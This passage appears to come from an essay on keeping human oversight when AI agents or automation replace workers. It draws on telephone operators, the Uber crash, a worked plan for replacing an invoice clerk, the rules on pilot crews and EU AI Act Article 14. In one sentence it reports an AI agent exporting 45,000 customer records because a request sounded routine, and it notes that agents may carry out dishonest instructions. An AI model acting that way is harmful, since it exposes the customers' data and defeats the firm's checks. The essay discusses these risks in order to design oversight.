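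Firms may now be hiring fewer people to learn in this way. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from the largest American payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, even after they accounted for firm-wide changes. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

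By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. Both results can be true, because a firm that stops hiring beginners may leave its existing staff's pay and hours unchanged. Both studies' data predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

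Beginners who do get jobs may learn less from their colleagues. One employee Anthropic interviewed said junior people "don't come to me with questions as often". A senior engineer at the same company thought the tools made juniors more productive and bolder in what they attempted.

It is also uncertain how much experience a reviewer needs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. When sessions ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success in 15 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of such sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 per cent.

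Across all sessions, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level. That is encouraging, because a firm can train someone to a working knowledge of a subject faster than to mastery. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went well may have looked more expert. And the study measured whether people got what they wanted, not whether they noticed a hidden error.

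### Who takes the blame

A person who cannot catch the machine's mistakes may still take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over in confusing conditions.

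A later case shows the same pattern. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee whose job was to watch the road was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the employee's inattention but also criticised Uber for not guarding against it. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

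The person can still be at fault, even if Elish's argument is right. Watching a phone instead of the road is negligent, and people may take less care if they know they will never have to answer for a mistake. But punishing one employee does not make the next one able to watch an uneventful road attentively for hours.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and made a related criticism. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that a promise of human review makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. An agency that might have had to prove its software was reliable can point to the official who signs each decision. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before they introduce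 the algorithm.

This criticism is strong when the reviewer has little time, information or authority. The Robodebt officers, for example, could see that debts were wrong but had no power to stop them. The criticism is weaker when people add something the software lacks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

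A manager who only checks an agent's arithmetic is unlikely to improve its invoices, and may make them worse by overruling it when it is right. She is more likely to help if she receives fewer invoices, sees the original documents, and has time to call the supplier.

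## Deciding whether a person can be removed

Before a firm asks how a manager should supervise an AI agent, it has to decide whether to remove the clerk whose work the agent will do. The history of telephone and elevator operators suggests an argument for caution:

1. Operators performed informal checks while doing other work.
2. Automation removed those checks along with the operators.
3. Substitutes came late or not at all.
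4. People in today's workflows perform similar checks.

If all four premises are true, a firm that removes such people without providing substitutes will lose oversight it did not know it had.

### How well the argument holds up

Operators did many useful things besides connecting calls and driving cars, but fewer of these were informal checks than the stories suggest. For instance, answering emergency calls in Randalia and helping AT&T's callers with faulty lines were part of the job. Most accounts of operators who did more are fond memories. The evidence is strongest for knowledge that operators picked up in passing, such as where the doctor was having dinner, because accounts from several towns agree.

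Telephone and elevator operators are also vivid examples, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from them. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast call switching, which affected nearly everything else AT&T did, with laundry, where washing machines and dryers replaced hand work and little else had to change. A historian who had studied only laundries might conclude that removing people does not reduce oversight. The operators' history shows what can be lost when an intermediary deals with many other people, but not how often such losses occur.

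The second premise is true of some checks. A dial exchange, for example, had no replacement for an operator who knew whose baby was due. But assistance operators or the equipment took over other checks, and automation also ended some of the harm that operators did, such as mishearing numbers and listening in on calls. A defender of automation can argue that the gains outweighed the losses. For a city subscriber who made several calls a day, fewer wrong numbers may well have been worth more than an operator's occasional help. Nobody seems to have published the comparison for elevators, but Waymo's crash figures show that a machine can be much safer than the people it replaces.

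This is a good reason not to have kept the operators, but it does not justify failing to provide substitutes for them. A change can reduce total harm while increasing one kind of harm, and a company can often correct that increase without giving up the overall benefit. London's callers benefited from dialling and then from 999 as well. Anyone defending the lack of a substitute would have to show that its cost would have outweighed the harm it prevented, which is sometimes true but needs checking in each case.

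The third premise holds for some functions and fails for others. Engineers built the busy tone and the elevator's door contact from the start because the machines would have been useless or dangerous without them. Emergency numbers and call tracing took decades. For these later substitutes, the company that removed the operator bore little of the loss, which fell mainly on people who needed to report a fire or kept receiving obscene calls. A firm can use this pattern to predict which substitutes it is likely to neglect.

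There is little evidence on how often people perform informal checks in today's workflows. The London ambulance allocators and the Robodebt officers show that such checks exist, but organisations rarely count them. Even in aviation, which investigates its failures thoroughly, NASA researchers found no data on how often pilots prevent accidents (Werfelman, 2018, *Cutting Back?*).

The most serious objection is that an AI system, unlike a relay, can listen and judge. Strowger's switch could not ask a caller what he meant by jiggling the hook. An AI agent can read the email that came with an invoice, notice that the supplier's address has changed and that the firm has never bought forty printers before, and ask about both. It can do this for every invoice without getting bored. The checks that disappeared from the switchboard might therefore survive, or even improve, in a workflow that uses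 AI.

This objection defeats any general rule that a person must stay, but it does not show that a particular agent will perform a particular check. An agent can judge only the information it receives, and nobody may have told it that the loading bay is empty. It may also fail to use an ability it has, as when the agent at the financial firm exported 45,000 customer records because a request sounded routine. If a firm uses the same model at every desk, all the copies may overlook the same thing. An agent may also carry out a dishonest instruction that a clerk would have refused. A firm has to find out which of these problems its own agent has.

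### Replacing an invoice clerk

What survives of the argument is a reason to remove people in a certain order:

1. List what the person notices, stops, knows, records and refuses.
2. Name a substitute for each item, or decide openly to do without one.
3. Run the person and the machine together.
4. Remove the person from part of the system.
5. Measure the results.
6. Keep a way back.

Suppose a clerk matches 30,000 invoices a year to orders and approves those under $50,000, and her firm wants to replace her with an AI agent. Her job description will cover the matching but little else. To find out what else she does, the firm could ask her to note, for a month, every task that the procedure does not require. It could also ask the warehouse and the suppliers what they call her about. She may leave things out if she thinks she is training her replacement, so the firm should first tell her what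 will happen to her job.

| | What the clerk does | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Spots an invoice that matches its order but gives a new bank account | The agent compares it with earlier invoices, and an employee calls the supplier |
| Stops | Holds the payment until she has an answer | The payment system blocks any held invoice, whatever the agent concludes |
| Knows | Has seen that the loading bay is empty | Warehouse staff confirm each delivery in a record the agent can read |
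| Records | Writes down almost nothing about why she hesitated | The payment system saves what the agent read and did |
| Refuses | Will not approve an invoice for goods that never arrived | Payment requires a delivery record, and an override needs two people and goes to the auditor |

The list should also include the harm the clerk does. She may pay her friends' companies first or lose invoices, and a dishonest clerk may be involved in fraud. Some of what she knows will be irreplaceable. If she has heard that a supplier is the manager's brother-in-law, no database is likely to record this, and the firm may have to accept losing that knowledge.

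Other companies' experience can help with the list. Feigenbaum and Gross recount that in 1904 AT&T extensively tested independent companies' automatic exchanges in five cities, including Chicago and Dayton, and that it later learned from exchanges it had bought.

For the next six months the clerk and the agent both process every invoice without seeing each other's answers, and the clerk's decision still counts. Operator and automation also overlapped in some of Otis's 1925 elevators. The car answered calls automatically, but a panel still showed the operator which landing buttons people had pressed. Elevator World considers the panel redundant, though the panel would have let an operator notice a call that the car had missed.

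Suppose the clerk finds 120 errors in those six months, the agent finds 142, and 114 of them are the same. Together they found 148. If their misses are independent, a standard estimate of the true total is 120 × 142 ÷ 114, or about 149, so only one or two errors got past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true total is higher. The agent found more errors, but the firm should study the six that only the clerk found. If she found them all by calling suppliers, the firm needs to replace those calls.

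Six months is long enough to measure common errors but not rare ones. If criminals send the firm six fake invoices a year, about three will arrive during the trial, too few to distinguish a good agent from a poor one. The firm can plant fake invoices instead. If the agent catches all of 60, its miss rate for that kind of fake is probably below 5 per cent, since an agent that missed one in twenty would catch all 60 less than 5 per cent of the time. This test doesn't measure how well the agent catches types of fraud that nobody thought to plant.

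The next table compares a year's costs, using invented figures. There are 300 ordinary errors, which cost $500 each if missed, and six fake invoices of $20,000 each. The clerk catches 240 of the errors and five of the fakes. The agent catches 285 of the errors but only three of the fakes, because it does not call anyone. The last column adds an employee who calls any supplier that is new or changes its bank account, using the number already on file. The 400 calls cost $15 each and catch two more fakes.

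| | Clerk | Agent alone | Agent and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $60,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Ordinary errors missed | $30,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Fake invoices paid | $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $77,500 | $43,500 |

The agent alone catches 94 per cent of all errors and fakes, compared with the clerk's 80 per cent, but the ones it misses cost the firm more. A manager who compared only error rates would not see this. Replacing the clerk with the agent alone would still save $32,500 overall, and a manager satisfied with that total might not consider spending another $6,000 on telephone calls, which would prevent $40,000 in losses. If the fakes averaged more than $36,250, replacing the clerk with the agent alone would lose money, but the agent with the calls would still be cheaper than the clerk.

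The table leaves out costs that fall on others. If the agent wrongly holds 1 per cent of good invoices, about 300 payments a year will arrive late, and a small supplier may be unable to pay its own staff. That loss appears in the supplier's accounts, so the firm is likely to neglect it, much as tram companies could not count the value of a journey without harassment. To account for the loss, the firm would have to record late payments and ask suppliers about them.

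If the trial goes well, the firm can give the agent part of the work, perhaps invoices under $1,000 from established suppliers. These are the easiest invoices, so the agent's results will look better than they would on the rest. The firm can compare the agent with the clerk more fairly by dividing these invoices between them at random. Starting with part of the work also limits the damage if something goes wrong, whereas the London Ambulance Service put every patient at risk by changing its whole control room in one morning.

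The ambulance service was able to go back to telephoning the stations on the second day because its staff still knew how. Two years later, many of them might have left or forgotten. The invoice firm could have someone match one invoice in twenty by hand, without seeing the agent's answer. At the clerk's old pace, this would take about twelve or thirteen working days a year. It would keep staff in practice and provide independent answers to compare with the agent's, like the hand-calculated debts that showed how unreliable Robodebt's averaging was. The firm should also decide beforehand what would make it bring the clerk back, such as paying two fake invoices in three months. Otherwise, the managers who promised the savings will decide whether the results are bad enough to bring the clerk back.

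### Flight engineers and second pilots

Aviation regulators have had to decide formally whether a crew member can be removed. Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who monitored and operated the engines, fuel and other systems while two pilots flew. As automatic systems took over this work, manufacturers designed aircraft for two pilots. In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the DC-9-80 to fly with two pilots. The main pilots' union objected, and President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute within 120 days.

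The union argued that a third person eased the pilots' workload at busy times, helped look for other aircraft, and could help if a pilot fell ill. It also criticised the FAA's tests for using test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots and for leaving out the worst cases. Manufacturers and airlines replied that the third person could become bored and distract the others, and that if something interrupted the pilots, the interruptions should be stopped.

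McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with a crew of two and saw no safety reason to add a third person. They believed that the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310 could also be safe with two. The task force could draw on years of experience, because jets with two-person crews had been flying alongside those with three since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made 42 per cent of scheduled airline passenger departures in the United States. Accident rates had fallen sharply as two-person jets spread, though the task force did not claim that smaller crews were the reason.

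McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. Asking staff may therefore be an unreliable way for a firm to decide whether a person can be removed.

Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined the idea for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. It compared these flights with normal ones task by task, using two simulator experiments, interviews and a survey.

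| What the second pilot does | What happens without one at the controls |
|---|---|
| Cross-checks the other pilot's decisions and actions | Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but the pilot would have to check the rest alone |
| Notices if the other pilot becomes ill or drowsy | Current sensors are less accurate than a colleague, who took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation study |
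| Shares the flying, navigation and radio work | The lone pilot does all three, and has to wake the other if it becomes too much |
| Takes over when needed | A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes |

A co-pilot can informally check a colleague for illness by seeing him sweat, change colour or press the wrong buttons, and asking if he is all right. A system that looks for odd inputs would not detect the illness for a long time during a cruise that requires no inputs. The researchers also considered needs that a job description might omit. A lone pilot cannot leave to use the toilet, and may have to hand over to someone still half asleep.

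In an experiment by Rutten and colleagues, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to during a medical emergency. The mistake lasted until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. But crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had been resting. Few pilots took part, so neither result is precise. The manufacturers also gave the researchers few details of their planned equipment, which limits what the study can show about future cockpits.

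EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, there was not enough evidence to show that one pilot alone in the cruise would be as safe as two. Companies that want to remove the second pilot therefore have to show that the substitutes work, although EASA did not find such flights dangerous. A single pilot for the whole flight would be a further step. EASA wants to see the benefit of new cockpit technology demonstrated first in normal flights with two pilots, like the parallel run in the invoice example.

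An earlier NASA and FAA experiment compared flights with two pilots, two pilots with one resting, and one pilot alone. As Werfelman describes it, 36 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, sometimes with failures such as a fuel leak or false airspeed readings. All of them landed safely, but when things went wrong, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload and skipped tasks, and two-pilot crews used checklists more accurately. Two pilots could also pool their knowledge, for example of a suitable nearby airport that airlines seldom used. The pilots rated even a normal flight alone as unacceptable, but they had a stake in the answer and were used to flying in pairs.

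A regulator may approve a substitute for a person and then not check it closely for years. In 1984 the FAA began letting one pilot with special training fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. It expected the arrangement to produce useful safety data. Training companies later held the exemptions and approved the pilots. The FAA did not begin an in-depth review of compliance until 2024, according to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). It found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator and falsified checks. Of the 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or could not extend it.

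The training companies had no involvement with pilots after approving them, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had lapsed. The substitute was formally in place, but nobody was accountable for whether it still worked. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end the exemptions.

The FAA's accident figures do not show how much a second pilot adds to safety. According to the notice, these jets had about twice the accident rate of other Citations, but both groups were flown by one pilot, so the aircraft's design or the pilots' training could explain the gap. The rate is also per aircraft, so it does not account for how much each one flew. Yet AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, described the comparison as one with two-pilot flights.

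Industry groups called the decision "all-or-nothing" because it also punished operators who had followed the rules. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that they asked for the data behind it. They have since suggested combining training with an approved modification to the aircraft, and Bedford agreed to keep talking. If the FAA had measured the results from 1984, it might have been able to withdraw permission from only the unsafe operators.

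### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the design of oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. A related article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, and with the authority that the Robodebt officers lacked.

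Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

European law already requires two pilots on commercial flights by jets and by other aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. The United States requires two pilots on any aircraft certified for two, unless the FAA grants an exemption. The table compares how far these rules preserve the functions that operators performed.

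| Function | Article 14 | Two-pilot rules |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Partly, if the overseer notices them | Yes, through cross-checking |
| Handling emergencies | Partly, since a person can stop the system | Yes |
| Local knowledge | No | Partly, since two pilots know more than one |
| Deterring abuse | No | Partly, since a colleague is watching |
| Attribution | No, though another article requires automatic logs | No, though other rules require flight recorders |
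| Refusing a wrongful order | Partly, since a person can reject the system's output | Partly, since the other pilot can object |
| Reassuring the public | Only indirectly | Yes |

Article 14 helps someone who disagrees with an AI system, but it does not protect a clerk who disagrees with her manager or require a company to find out what an employee was checking before replacing her. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, because matching suppliers' bills is not one of the listed uses. Reclaiming welfare benefits is a listed use, but the Act might not have covered Robodebt's averaging, because it is not meant to cover software that only follows fixed rules written by people.

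When an AI system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two reviewers looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

A rule that requires a second pilot preserves even the functions that nobody has listed, such as noticing that a colleague has turned pale. It also costs more and may keep people in jobs that a machine could do better. American law allows exemptions, but the applicant has to show that the change will provide equivalent safety or will not harm safety. The AI Act has no similar test for removing an employee, so a firm that replaces its invoice clerk can decide whether to find out what problems the clerk was catching.
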